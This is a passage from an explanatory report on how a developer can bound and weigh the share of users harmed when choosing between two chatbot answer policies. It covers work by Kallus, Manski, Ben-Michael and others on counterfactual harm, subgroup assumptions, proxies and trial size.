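The outer E averages over users with different attributes. The lower limit adds up the losses in groups that do worse on average under B. The upper limit holds because B can harm only people who would do well under A and badly under B, so the harmed share of a group can't exceed either the share who would do well under A or the share who would do badly under B.

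Suppose the trial had recorded who was vulnerable and confirmed the earlier case in which detailed answers harm them, with success rates of 70% under A and 10% under B. At least 60% of vulnerable users would then do worse under B than under A, and the share of all users who do worse would be between 6% and 16%. In the case where referrals fail vulnerable users, that range would be 0 to 16%. Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single value only if, among people with the same attributes, everyone has the same outcome under at least one of the policies, a condition that rarely holds.

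Kallus applied the formulas to a French experiment that measured whether unemployed people found work within six months. Some of them received counseling from public or private providers. Public counseling did slightly better on average than private counseling, so a government might switch to it, especially if it were cheaper. The lowest possible share of people harmed by the switch was zero when calculated without their attributes, but above zero once these were included, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch would therefore have kept some people from finding work within six months. The attributes were enough to reveal this harm even though they did not predict outcomes very well. They do not show which individuals would be harmed, though Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average effect is negative.

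The range of 0 to 18% also depends on what counts as harm. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes three accounts. The calculation uses the counterfactual account, on which people are harmed if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe how someone would otherwise have fared, but the other two accounts rely only on things that can be observed. On the temporal account, people are harmed if they are worse off than before, so the developer would need to record each participant's condition before the trial as well as after it. On the non-comparative account, people are harmed if they are badly off, which the trial already measures as 30% of users under A and 18% under B.

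### Counting harm for more than lost benefit

Many people think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to help them. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, build this into the choice of policy by giving harm and benefit different weights. Suppose harming one user counts as much as failing to help r users. The net benefit of moving everyone from A to B is then

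(12 + h) − r × h

If h is 18, this is 30 − 18r, which is positive when r is below about 1.67, so B is then better whatever the true share harmed. (The weight r applies to anyone B harms, whereas w applied to vulnerable users whatever B did to them.) If r is larger, the better policy depends on h. A developer that minimizes its largest possible regret and must choose one policy for everyone should use B up to a weight of about 2.33. If it can split users between the policies and r is 2, it should give B to two thirds of them.

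Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to data on 5,735 intensive-care patients to study right heart catheterization, in which doctors insert a catheter into the pulmonary artery to help with diagnosis. Doctors did not assign the procedure at random, so the results rely on the assumption that the recorded attributes account for the differences between patients. The procedure raised the 30-day death rate by an estimated 4.5 percentage points on average, but it may save some patients by leading to the right treatment.

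The best rule depended greatly on the weights given to harm and benefit. A rule that used the procedure for almost everyone could have harmed up to 30% of patients, while one that used it for almost nobody could have failed to help up to 25%. The rule chosen by weighing harm and benefit equally could have harmed up to 6% and failed to help more than 18%. It also led to fewer expected deaths than the most cautious rule, so a planner who weighs harm heavily must accept more deaths overall in exchange for fewer caused by the procedure.

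A developer can also set a limit on the share of users harmed and choose the most successful policy within it. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) shows that this is equivalent to choosing a weight on harm. Under the best rule, people with given attributes receive the treatment only if the share it helps is more than 1 + β times the share it harms, and a stricter limit means a larger β. A developer unsure how much worse harm is than a missed benefit can therefore choose a limit and see what weight it implies.

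Without attributes, to be certain of harming no more than 5% of users, the hypothetical developer could give B to only 28% of them, chosen at random, which would lower the mean to 73.3%. Wu and colleagues note that the worst case behind such figures requires an extreme relationship between a person's outcomes under the two treatments. People who do well under one treatment are often more likely to do well under the other, and if that is true here, B harms at most 12.6% of users. B would then be better than A in every remaining case up to a harm weight of about 1.95.

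Knowing people's attributes can greatly reduce how much benefit is lost by limiting harm. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) develops a method for deciding which individuals can safely receive a treatment. For each new person, it tests the hypothesis that the treatment would harm them, and treats them only if the test rejects that hypothesis. The trial never shows a participant's outcome both with and without treatment, but one outcome is sometimes enough to rule out harm. The treatment cannot have harmed a participant who received it and did well, and it could not have harmed an untreated participant who did badly. The method counts everyone else as a possible case of harm, using either the treated or the untreated group, whichever gives the tighter limit on harm for people with similar attributes.

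With this method, the chance that a new person both receives the treatment and is harmed by it stays below the chosen limit, provided the trial is randomized. The guarantee holds for a trial of any size and doesn't require a correct model of the outcomes, but the new person must come from the same population as the participants.

Jin and Egami tested the method on an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. They counted an outcome as good if the person's belief score, out of 100, ended up below 50. Among the 667 people set aside for the test, 27.4% of those who had the persuasive conversation and 10.0% of those who had a neutral one had a good outcome. Based on these averages alone, the persuasive conversation could have harmed up to 10% of people. Using attributes such as age, politics and the initial strength of the belief lowered that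 estimated maximum to 3.9%. When Jin and Egami set a limit of 2.5%, one version of the method still gave the persuasive conversation to 605 of the 667 people, with an estimated success rate of 25.4%. The estimates of harm have standard errors of about one percentage point, so the test does not show precisely how much harm the method avoided.

A limit of this kind still applies to the population as a whole. If B harmed 2.5% of users, all of them in the vulnerable 10%, it would harm a quarter of that group. Jin and Egami suggest running the procedure separately within each group that needs protection, but the developer would need to know who belongs to each group.

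The method also needs attributes that predict who benefits. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) simulated treating only people whose predicted benefit was above a cutoff, with the aim of keeping the harm rate below 10%. No cutoff met that limit in any of three scenarios. Where the measured attributes were only weakly related to the treatment's effect, greatly reducing harm meant giving up nearly all the benefit. Even where they were strongly related, the best cutoff left a harm rate of around 40%.

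Redesigning the policy may then be more useful than restricting who gets it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) divides the share of users harmed according to how the harm comes about. With the health chatbot, some users might follow advice that is wrong for them, while others might put off seeing a doctor because they already have an answer. If most of the harm could come from delay, the developer could keep the detailed answer and add a firmer recommendation to see a doctor. According to the paper, where to set the limit on harm is a value judgment that depends on the application.

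### Objections to counting the people harmed

The statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this whole approach "dangerously misguided" because it makes decisions depend on outcomes nobody can observe. They want doctors to choose treatments by their expected results instead.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object to the unequal weights. A planner saves one person either by withholding a treatment that would kill a patient or by giving one that would save a patient. To weigh these differently, the planner has to regard one option as acting and the other as doing nothing. That distinction is hard to justify for a chatbot, since a referral is also an answer and can leave someone worse off.

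Two developers with the same evidence and values can reach different decisions because each uses its current policy as the baseline. Suppose both count harm twice as much as lost benefit. For a developer that currently uses A, the net effect of switching to B is between −6 and +12 points, so it may hesitate. For one that currently uses B, switching to A would harm between 12% and 30% of users and help at most 18%. The net effect would be between −42 and −24 points, so it should certainly keep B.

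Sarvet and Stensrud prefer to define a treatment as harmful to a patient if people with the same relevant attributes have a worse expected outcome under it than under the alternative. By this definition, B harms vulnerable users if their mean outcome is lower under B, which a trial could test if it recorded vulnerability. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that the two ways of analyzing harm lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

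*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) proves that when a measure of loss depends on each user's outcome under every policy, a trial can settle which policy is better only if the measure is *additive*. An additive measure scores the outcome under each policy separately and adds up the scores, with no extra penalty for a particular combination, such as doing well under A and badly under B. If there are only two policies, every additive measure ranks them the same way as some ordinary measure based only on what actually happened. The hypothetical developer therefore can't weigh harm more heavily than lost benefit and also expect the trial always to identify the better policy. With three or more policies, additive measures can express preferences that ordinary ones cannot.

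Adding a third policy can also make the ranking circular. *Counterfactual harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2026) gives an invented example with three ways of treating latent tuberculosis.

| Treatment | Outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1/6 die; 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis; 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics; 1/6 recover without side effects |

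At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always chose the option that harmed no more patients than it helped could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and end up worse than at the start. This happens because the doctor counts how many patients do worse but ignores how much worse.

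This cannot happen when outcomes are only good or bad and the weights are equal, because the share helped minus the share harmed equals the difference between the averages. A developer that scores answers on a longer scale and compares several policies could encounter it.

These objections are convincing reasons not to use a harm weight to choose between A and B automatically, particularly when the weight depends on which policy came first. They are less convincing as reasons not to calculate the share of users harmed at all. A developer that learns B could harm up to 18% of users has a good reason to investigate further, even if it still chooses the policy with the best average.

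### Guarding against the worst group when nobody has labeled it

Group regret requires the developer to name a group and know its size. Machine-learning researchers have methods that avoid this by protecting every group above a chosen size, whoever belongs to it. They call the general approach *distributionally robust optimization*, or *fairness without demographics* when the aim is to protect social groups that the data do not identify. The usual objective is to choose the model or policy with the smallest value of

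the largest average loss in any group that makes up at least a share α of users

The worst such group consists of the people with the highest losses, so we don't need to know anything else about them. If a bad outcome counts as a loss of 1 and a good one as 0, we can calculate the objective from the trial's two averages alone.

| Minimum size of group (α) | Bad outcomes in the worst group under A | Bad outcomes in the worst group under B |
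| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 90% |
| 30% | 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 36% |

The two policies tie for a group of 10%, and B is better for the larger groups. No choice of α favors A, even if B fails every vulnerable user and A would have worked for all of them. This is because the method finds the worst-off people under each policy separately, and they may be different people. It protects users who do badly under a policy, but not necessarily users who do worse than they would have under the other policy.

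Kaji and Cao (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, show that the people who would do worst under A cannot, as a group, do worse under B than B's own worst-off group of the same size. If the average in the bottom group is higher under B, then B must help the people who would have been at the bottom under A, taken as a group. Of the 30% of hypothetical users who do badly under A, at least 40% (12% of all users) do well under B. Kaji and Cao applied this reasoning to an experiment with small loans to poor households, where the average effects were mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They found that access to loans increased the value of livestock among the households that would otherwise have owned the least. But the guarantee does not cover vulnerable users who do well with a referral, because they would not be in the bottom group under A.

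To protect them, the developer would need to look at the worst-affected group, the people who lose the most when they move from A to B. Kallus gives limits for the average effect on such a group, which is between 0 and −100 points for the worst-affected 10% of users and between 0 and −36 for the worst-affected half. Both ranges are correct, but the first is too wide to guide a decision.

Distributionally robust methods have a further weakness when used to train models. A case can have a high loss because the model treats a certain kind of person badly, or because the outcome was recorded wrongly or was mostly luck. Suppose vulnerable users have an average loss of 0.5, most others have 0.1, and one record in ten contains an error that gives it a loss of 0.9 whatever the model does. A method that protects the worst 10% will then concentrate on the faulty records, which it can't improve, and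 reducing vulnerable users' losses won't lower the loss it minimizes. A smaller α makes the problem worse, because errors and bad luck can then fill the whole group.

To tell whether the worst results are recording errors or come from users whom the policy suits badly, the developer could have a second judge rescore those cases and could follow the same users over several conversations. Recording errors should mostly disappear on a second look, but users whom the policy suits badly should keep getting poor results.

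A more recent method, ROME, makes it harder for unrelated bad cases to count as a group. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) describes how it learns hidden groups from recorded attributes, without anyone defining them in advance, and then tries to reduce the average error in the worst group. In tests on real data, the researchers checked the results on groups that they had defined by combinations of attributes and had not shown to the method during training. They warn that low error in the worst group does not guarantee other kinds of fairness. ROME predicts outcomes and does not choose between policies, so a developer could use it to find groups worth studying but would still have to compare A and B within them. During development, it also needs attributes that bear on fairness, which the hypothetical trial did not record.

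## Narrow the range with assumptions and outside data

The trial leaves open some implausible cases, such as one where referrals work for every vulnerable user and detailed answers work for none. Without another trial, the developer can rule out such cases only by adding an assumption or outside data, and its conclusion then depends on what it added. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Li and colleagues call the *Law of Diminishing Credibility*.

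### Limit how much the groups can differ

In *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*, Manski (2018) proposes *bounded-variation assumptions* for doctors who know a patient's risk only from broad averages. The doctor sets limits on a group's outcomes, or on how much outcomes can differ between two groups, without having to state exact values.

Suppose the developer assumes that the success rates of vulnerable and other users differ by at most 20 percentage points under each policy. Let r be the other users' success rate under A, and let g be the difference between the groups, so that the vulnerable users' rate is r + g. Then

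0.70 = 0.9r + 0.1(r + g) = r + 0.1g

so r is 0.70 − 0.1g, and the vulnerable users' rate is

0.70 + 0.9g

Since g is between −0.20 and +0.20, between 52% and 88% of vulnerable users do well under A. The same steps for B give 0.82 + 0.9g, or 64% to 100%. Moving vulnerable users from A to B therefore changes the share who do well by between −24 points (64 − 88) and +48 points (100 − 52).

If the limit is D points, the effect lies between 12 − 1.8D and 12 + 1.8D, as long as no success rate reaches 0 or 100%. The whole range is above zero only if D is below about 6.7.

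| Largest assumed difference | Vulnerable users under A | Vulnerable users under B | Effect of B on them | Share of them who get B | Largest group regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | −100 to +100 | 50% | 50 |
| 40 points | 34 to 100% | 46 to 100% | −54 to +66 | 55% | 29.7 |
| 20 points | 52 to 88% | 64 to 100% | −24 to +48 | 67% | 16 |
| 10 points | 61 to 79% | 73 to 91% | −6 to +30 | 83% | 5 |
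| 5 points | 65.5 to 74.5% | 77.5 to 86.5% | +3 to +21 | 100% | 0 |

The last two columns show the results of the minimax-regret formula for a developer that can recognize vulnerable users at deployment. With a limit of 20 points, the developer gives B to two thirds of these users, and their largest group regret falls from 50 points to 16.

The exact limit matters less to a developer that can recognize vulnerable users but must give them all the same policy. Its choice depends only on the midpoint of the range of effects, which is above zero for every limit in the table, so it would give them all B.

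The assumption also helps a developer that can't tell users apart. Without it, using B for everyone is certain to be the best available policy only if a vulnerable user's outcome counts less than 2.2 times as much as anyone else's. With a 20-point limit, the worst case for vulnerable users is much milder, so the threshold rises to 6.

### Where a limit could come from

The 20-point limit is a stronger assumption than it may look, because it rules out both of the earlier example cases. When detailed answers harmed vulnerable users, 10% of them did well under B, compared with 90% of other users. When referrals failed vulnerable users, the two groups were 50 points apart under A. A developer that thinks either case is plausible can't assume this limit.

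The best support for a limit would be other trials that reported outcomes for vulnerable users separately, ideally trials that tested similar advice and measured outcomes in the same way. Without these, the developer could ask doctors and debt advisers how large a difference they consider possible. Manski thinks it unrealistic to expect doctors to calculate in their heads what such limits imply, and suggests software that asks them for the limits and does the calculation. Psychologists have found that doctors' predictions tend to be less accurate than statistical ones, even when the doctors have extra information about the patient, but doctors may still be able to supply useful limits.

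An assumption about the direction of an effect is often easier to defend than one about its size. Manski considers a 40-year-old woman for whom a standard calculator gives a 9% lifetime risk of breast cancer. The calculator does not account for alcohol use, and about 3.4% of women drink heavily. From these figures alone, the risk for a heavy drinker could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Research on alcohol and cancer supports assuming that heavy drinking does not lower the risk, and this assumption raises the bottom of the range to 9%. If a doctor also assumes that the risk for women who do not drink heavily is at least 8%, the range for heavy drinkers becomes 9% to 37%.

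The developer could similarly assume that vulnerable users do no better than others under either policy. Together with the 20-point limit, this narrows the effect of B on them to between −6 and +30 points. B would then certainly be better for them if the groups differed by less than 13.3 points, twice the earlier figure. The assumption is plausible for detailed answers, which looked less safe for vulnerable people in the scoring experiment by Kempermann and colleagues. It is less obvious for referrals, because people with a chronic illness may already have a doctor to call, so a referral could work better for them than for a healthy user who has none.

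Small errors in such assumptions can have large effects. Manski's upper limit of 37% for heavy drinkers assumes that the other 96.6% of women have a risk of at least 8%. If their risk could be as low as 7.5%, the upper limit would be about 52%. In the chatbot example, a one-point error in the other users' success rate changes the implied rate for vulnerable users by nine points.

### When the data contradict an assumption

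The available data can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. Manski gives an example about the life expectancy of 50-year-old American men. Official tables gave Black men another 26.6 years on average and white men 29.7, but did not separate men with high blood pressure from men without it. One could make the strong assumption that race makes no difference once blood pressure is known. This gives two equations with two unknowns, whose solution is 41.0 more years for men without high blood pressure and 7.3 for men with it. Both figures fall outside the ranges that the tables allow, so the assumption is false.

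Manski then tries weaker assumptions: that men with high blood pressure do not live longer than other men of the same race, and that white men live between zero and 2.5 years longer than Black men with the same blood pressure status. Under these assumptions, Black men with high blood pressure would have a life expectancy of 14.7 to 22.9 more years, and those without it 29.4 to 35.4. The published average of 26.6 years is outside both ranges, so a doctor who relied on it would misjudge the life expectancy of Black men of that age whether or not they had high blood pressure.

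These ranges are narrow partly because the assumptions only just fit the data. With a limit of 2 years instead of 2.5, no solution exists. An assumption that the data almost rule out leaves few possible cases, which can make a conclusion look precise. A developer should check how far it can tighten each limit before contradicting the data, and be suspicious if it can hardly tighten the limit at all.

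The hypothetical trial can't check the 20-point limit this way because it produced only one average per policy, and any average is consistent with no difference between the groups. To test assumptions about differences, the developer would need results from several populations with different shares of vulnerable users.

### Combine results for separate attributes

The developer may also find another company's trial that reports results by age and by illness, but not for people who are both older and ill. Suppose 30% of that trial's participants are older and 20% are ill, and detailed answers work for 82% of all participants, 80% of the older ones and 70% of the ill ones. If the company also reports that 10% are both older and ill, the success rate in this group must be at least 40%, which is the rate if detailed answers worked for everyone who was only older or only ill. If only 2% are both,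 the rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

This is the problem that Li and colleagues studied with the diabetes drug empagliflozin, where results for three separate attributes revealed almost nothing about patients with a particular combination. They then added a bounded-variation assumption: when two groups differ in only one attribute, their rates of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death differ by at most 5 percentage points. (The formula they print for this compares one group on the drug with another on placebo, apparently by mistake, since the type of assumption they cite compares groups on the same treatment.)

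| Patients | On the drug | On placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Younger men, lower blood sugar | 6.0 to 13.4% | 10.3 to 13.5% |
| Older men, lower blood sugar | 6.3 to 15.9% | 15.2 to 17.3% |
| Younger women, higher blood sugar | 2.1 to 15.5% | 10.5 to 14.2% |
| Older women, higher blood sugar | 4.4 to 17.9% | 13.4 to 19.2% |

Across all eight combinations, the ranges are at most 13.5 points wide for the drug and 5.8 for the placebo, down from almost 100. But for every combination, the drug and placebo ranges still overlap, so a doctor could not tell which treatment was better. Li and colleagues chose the 5-point limit as an illustration and do not claim that doctors should believe it.

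The placebo ranges are probably narrower because the assumption barely fits the placebo results. The rate was 15.5% among older patients on placebo and 9.3% among younger ones, a difference of 6.2 points. If age alone can account for at most 5 of those points, the rest must come from differences in sex and blood sugar between the age groups, and few combinations of rates are consistent with that.

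Li and colleagues recommend that researchers release individual records, with protection for patients' privacy. A company that has such records can calculate results for combinations of attributes without any of these assumptions. It could publish those results, or at least the number of participants with each combination. Publishing the counts takes little effort and can narrow the ranges considerably.

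### Estimate an attribute from a second dataset

A *proxy* is a recorded characteristic that helps predict an unrecorded one. US lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for products such as car loans, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses using census data. Such an analysis supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, study the case where one dataset contains outcomes and proxies, another contains proxies and the protected attribute, and individuals cannot be matched across the two. They prove that these data give only a range for the difference between groups, unless people with the same proxy value all have the same attribute or all have the same outcome.

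Suppose the developer can tell from its logs which trial participants had previously asked the chatbot about prescription drugs. These "flagged" participants are 10% of the total. According to a separate survey, 70% of flagged users are vulnerable, compared with one in 30 of the rest. In the trial, 61% of flagged users did well under A and 55% under B. Among the rest, 71% did well under A and 85% under B.

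Out of every 100 users under B, 10 are flagged. Of those 10, 7 are vulnerable and 5.5 do well. The 3 flagged users who aren't vulnerable can account for at most 3 of the 5.5 good outcomes, so the 7 vulnerable ones have between 2.5 and 5.5. The other 3 vulnerable users are among the 90 unflagged ones and could have between 0 and 3 good outcomes, so between 25% and 85% of all vulnerable users do well under B. The first row of the table gives this range, and the other rows give the ranges under additional assumptions.

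| Assumption | Vulnerable users under A | Vulnerable users under B | Effect of B on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the two datasets | 31 to 91% | 25 to 85% | −66 to +54 |
| Being vulnerable and being flagged both go with worse outcomes | 56.5 to 64% | 41.5 to 64% | −22.5 to +7.5 |
| Vulnerability makes no difference once the flag is known | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| The flagged users are exactly the vulnerable ones | 61% | 55% | −6 |

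The third assumption leads to a common method, which counts each user as vulnerable in proportion to the estimated probability that they are. Under this method, the two policies appear equally good for vulnerable users. But the method works only if vulnerable and other flagged users respond alike, which the developer has reason to doubt.

The second, weaker assumption is that vulnerable users do worse on average than other users with the same flag, and that flagged users do worse on average than unflagged users who are equally vulnerable. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) proves that under conditions of this kind, the true difference between the groups lies between two standard estimates. One is the estimate in the third row. The other assumes that the flag makes no difference once vulnerability is known, which is equivalent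 to Manski's refuted assumption about race and blood pressure.

All four rows also assume that the survey describes the trial's participants. If the people who answered it were unusually healthy, the 70% would be too low for the trial, and even the widest range could be wrong.

If the chatbot can see the same flag at deployment, the developer can use one policy for flagged users and another for the rest. Flagged users do better under A, 61% to 55%, and the rest do better under B. Giving each group its better policy would raise the population mean from 82% to 82.6%, and the developer would not need to know who is vulnerable. But this would not show whether vulnerable users were better off.

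### What happens when analysts treat a proxy as the truth

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighborhoods of 100 people. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and no one in the poor one. The rich neighborhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has 30 and 70. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a difference of 40 points. An analyst who assigns everyone to their neighborhood's majority group would find rates of 100% and 0%. In a second example, the lender favors disadvantaged applicants within each neighborhood, and the analyst finds a difference of 46 points when the true difference is 10.

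The errors go in a consistent direction because where people live is related to both their group and their chance of approval. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded race. Using location to assign people to their most likely group overstated the differences in approval rates between groups, by an amount that depended on how much certainty was required to assign someone. Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group understated the differences.

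LinkedIn uses the weighting method to check its own ranking systems. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, so it uses names and locations to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each group. It found no statistically significant differences between groups in two systems. Osoba and colleagues warn that when names and locations say little about a person's group, the method pulls measured differences toward zero. Their margins of error cover chance variation in the sample, but not the wider range of differences that are possible when the proxy is imperfect. The results are therefore weak evidence that the systems treat the groups equally.

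How informative a range is depends on the proxy. Kallus and colleagues used location and income as proxies for race and obtained wide ranges for racial differences in mortgage approval. Every range contained the true difference, but also zero. They then examined a formula for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, using as proxies genetic variants that are closely related to both race and the right dose. The results showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the formula was less likely to identify Asian patients than others, but not whether Black patients fared better or worse than white patients.

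A wide range can also support a firm conclusion. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the US tax authority, which does not observe race, audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. This range is wide, but even its lowest value is a serious disparity.

### Report the assumption with the conclusion

The developer should first report what the trial shows without further assumptions, then add assumptions one at a time, starting with the most credible. Readers can then stop at the last assumption they accept. *Precision medicine in cardiorenal and metabolic diseases with routinely collected clinical data* recommends this order for medical trials.

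For each conclusion, the developer can also state when it fails. In the example, it could report that B is better for vulnerable users if their success rate is within 6.7 points of other users' under both policies. It could add that if the difference could be as large as 20 points, B might be up to 24 points worse for them. A doctor who thinks a 15-point difference is likely can then see that the trial doesn't show which policy is better for vulnerable users. The doctor couldn't tell this if the developer reported only that B is better for them under reasonable assumptions.

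When the developer uses a proxy, the proxy's accuracy may be uncertain. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) advises analysts to recalculate their results under a range of plausible errors in the estimated probabilities. For instance, the developer could repeat its calculation assuming that 60%, and then 80%, of flagged users are vulnerable, instead of 70%.

The developer should choose its limits before it calculates which policy they favor. In the table above, changing the limit from 10 points to 5 turns an uncertain result into a clear one for B, and a team that wants to launch B could easily persuade itself that 5 points is reasonable.

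## Decide whether to record attributes in the next trial

The developer could run a second trial that records who is vulnerable, and might then not have to rely on assumptions or outside data. Manski pointed out in 1998 that the problem would in principle disappear if researchers recorded many of their subjects' attributes and reported outcomes for each group. But a trial of ordinary size might include only a few dozen vulnerable people. Results for so few are unreliable, and the developer has to decide whether they are still better than having none.

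Suppose again that vulnerable users are 10% of the user base and that the chatbot can recognize them at deployment.

### Regret when chance affects the result

When the trial is small, luck can make the worse policy look better. A group's *expected regret* is the chance that the developer picks the worse policy, multiplied by the difference between the two policies' true success rates. It is an average over all the results the trial might have produced, so even when it is low, the results of a particular trial can still favor the worse policy.

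The chance of a mistake depends on how the developer uses the results. *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) studies *conditional empirical success rules*. In the version that uses every recorded attribute, each group gets the policy that did better among its members in the trial, however small the lead.

Suppose 10 vulnerable people try each policy. The variance of an outcome that is either 0 or 1 is at most 0.25, so the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is at most

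√(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) = 0.224

or 22.4 percentage points. If the errors are roughly normal, the expected regret depends on the true difference as follows.

| True difference between the policies | Chance of picking the worse one | Expected group regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 48% | 0.5 points |
| 10 points | 33% | 3.3 points |
| 17 points | 22% | 3.8 points |
| 30 points | 9% | 2.7 points |
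| 50 points | 1% | 0.6 points |

Expected regret is small when the policies are nearly equal, because the developer often picks the wrong one but loses little, and when they are far apart, because a mistake would lose a lot but is unlikely. It is largest when they differ by about three quarters of a standard error, where it is about 0.17 times the standard error. *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kurisu, 2022) gives the same constant. The largest expected regret is therefore about 4 points with 10 vulnerable people per policy and 1.2 points with 100 per policy, where the standard error is 7.1 points.

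Without the attribute, the largest group regret was 50 points, even with unlimited participants and the best possible split. Recording the attribute for 20 vulnerable people would reduce that regret by more than 90%.

The normal approximation is rough with 10 people per policy. Each success rate can change only in steps of 10 percentage points, ties are common, and the variance is well below 0.25 if nearly everyone does well or nearly everyone does badly. Stoye (2009) calculated small-sample regret exactly. When outcomes are 0 or 1 and equal numbers of people try each policy, minimax regret leads to the same rule, with a coin toss to settle ties. In other small-sample designs, the best rule can be quite different.

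### How few people are enough

Manski's own calculation does not use the normal approximation. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded outcomes is likely to stray from its true value. If the true difference is δ, and n(A) and n(B) people in the group try each policy, the chance of picking the worse policy is at most

exp{−2δ² / [1/n(A) + 1/n(B)]}

Multiplying this by δ gives a limit on the expected regret. The limit is highest when δ is half the square root of 1/n(A) + 1/n(B), so the expected regret can never exceed

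½ × e^(−½) × √[1/n(A) + 1/n(B)]

This is 13.6 points with 10 people per policy and 4.3 points with 100. These figures are more than three times those from the normal approximation, but they hold for any sample size.

Manski then asks when a planner can be sure that choosing separately for each group is better than choosing one policy for everyone. If the planner chooses separately, regret over the whole population is at most the average of the groups' regret limits, weighted by their shares. Ignoring the attribute has a worst-case regret that more participants can't reduce. In the example, A might work for all vulnerable users and nobody else, while B works for everybody else and no vulnerable users. Treating everyone alike, or splitting users at random, then loses at least 10 points compared with giving each group its better policy. Choosing separately is certain to have the smaller maximum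 regret once its limit falls below 10 points.

Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, restates this condition in a form that is easy to apply. The table shows the smallest trials that meet the condition if each policy's participants have the same mix of groups as the user base.

| Share of users in the smaller group | Participants needed per policy | Of these, from the smaller group |
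| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 1% | about 2,200 | 22 |

Three vulnerable people per policy are too few to give a reliable answer. By the normal approximation, the vulnerable group's expected regret could still be about 7 points. Meeting the condition shows only that ignoring the attribute could be worse. The last row looks more demanding because a group of 1% can add at most one point to the population's regret, so the trial also has to be very precise about the other 99%.

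In the working-paper version of *Statistical treatment rules for heterogeneous populations*, Manski (2003) concluded that prevailing practice makes too little use of attributes. Researchers who omit subgroup results for being imprecise may be withholding figures that would improve decisions.

The developer can also choose how to recruit. If it recruits users at random, a trial with 100 people per policy will have 10 vulnerable people per policy on average, but a given policy has about a 6% chance of getting five or fewer. If it can find out who is vulnerable before the trial, it can set the number recruited from each group. Manski's limit on regret for the whole user base is lowest when about 19% of participants are vulnerable, nearly twice their share of users. Recruiting equal numbers from each group gives both groups the same limit. With either split, the developer has to weight the groups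 by their true shares when it calculates the population mean.

### Waiting for significant evidence of harm

Many developers would hesitate to change a health policy because of a small lead among a few dozen people. They might give vulnerable users B unless the trial shows statistically significant harm at the usual two-sided 5% level. They would then switch to A only if it led by at least 1.96 standard errors.

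| Vulnerable people per policy | Trial size per policy, if recruited at random | Largest regret, better policy in the sample | Largest regret, B unless harm is significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 3.8 points | 23 points |
| 30 | 300 | 2.2 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 7 points |
| 400 | 4,000 | 0.6 points | 3.6 points |

The significance rule increases the largest regret about sixfold, regardless of trial size. With 100 people per policy, its worst case is a true lead for A of about 12 points. The trial would miss such a lead 62% of the time, so vulnerable users would lose 7 points on average. The other rule's worst case is a lead of about 5 points, because it would rarely miss a 12-point lead.

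In return, a developer that follows the significance rule will almost never abandon B by mistake. If B is really better for vulnerable users, the largest expected regret is only 0.03 points. Tetenov, whose work Opocher reviews, lets planners weigh the two kinds of regret differently. By Tetenov's formula, the 5% rule would suit a developer that considered a point lost by wrongly abandoning B about 280 times as bad as a point lost by wrongly keeping it. Such a weight is hard to justify when both policies are ways of answering the same question. A developer that kept A for vulnerable users until B proved significantly better would have the same problem in reverse.

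A developer may have good reason to require more than a bare lead, such as the cost of switching policies or strong outside evidence for B. The developer should then include that cost or evidence in the calculation, because a 5% test measures neither.

### When to combine groups

Even if a few people are enough to choose for a group, Stoye shows that dividing users ever more finely, by age, illness, income and so on, can lead the developer to ignore its data. If the effect in one group provides no information about the effect in another, minimax regret always treats the groups separately, however few people each one has. As the number of groups grows, more and more of them have no participants at all, so the developer has no data to use when choosing for them.

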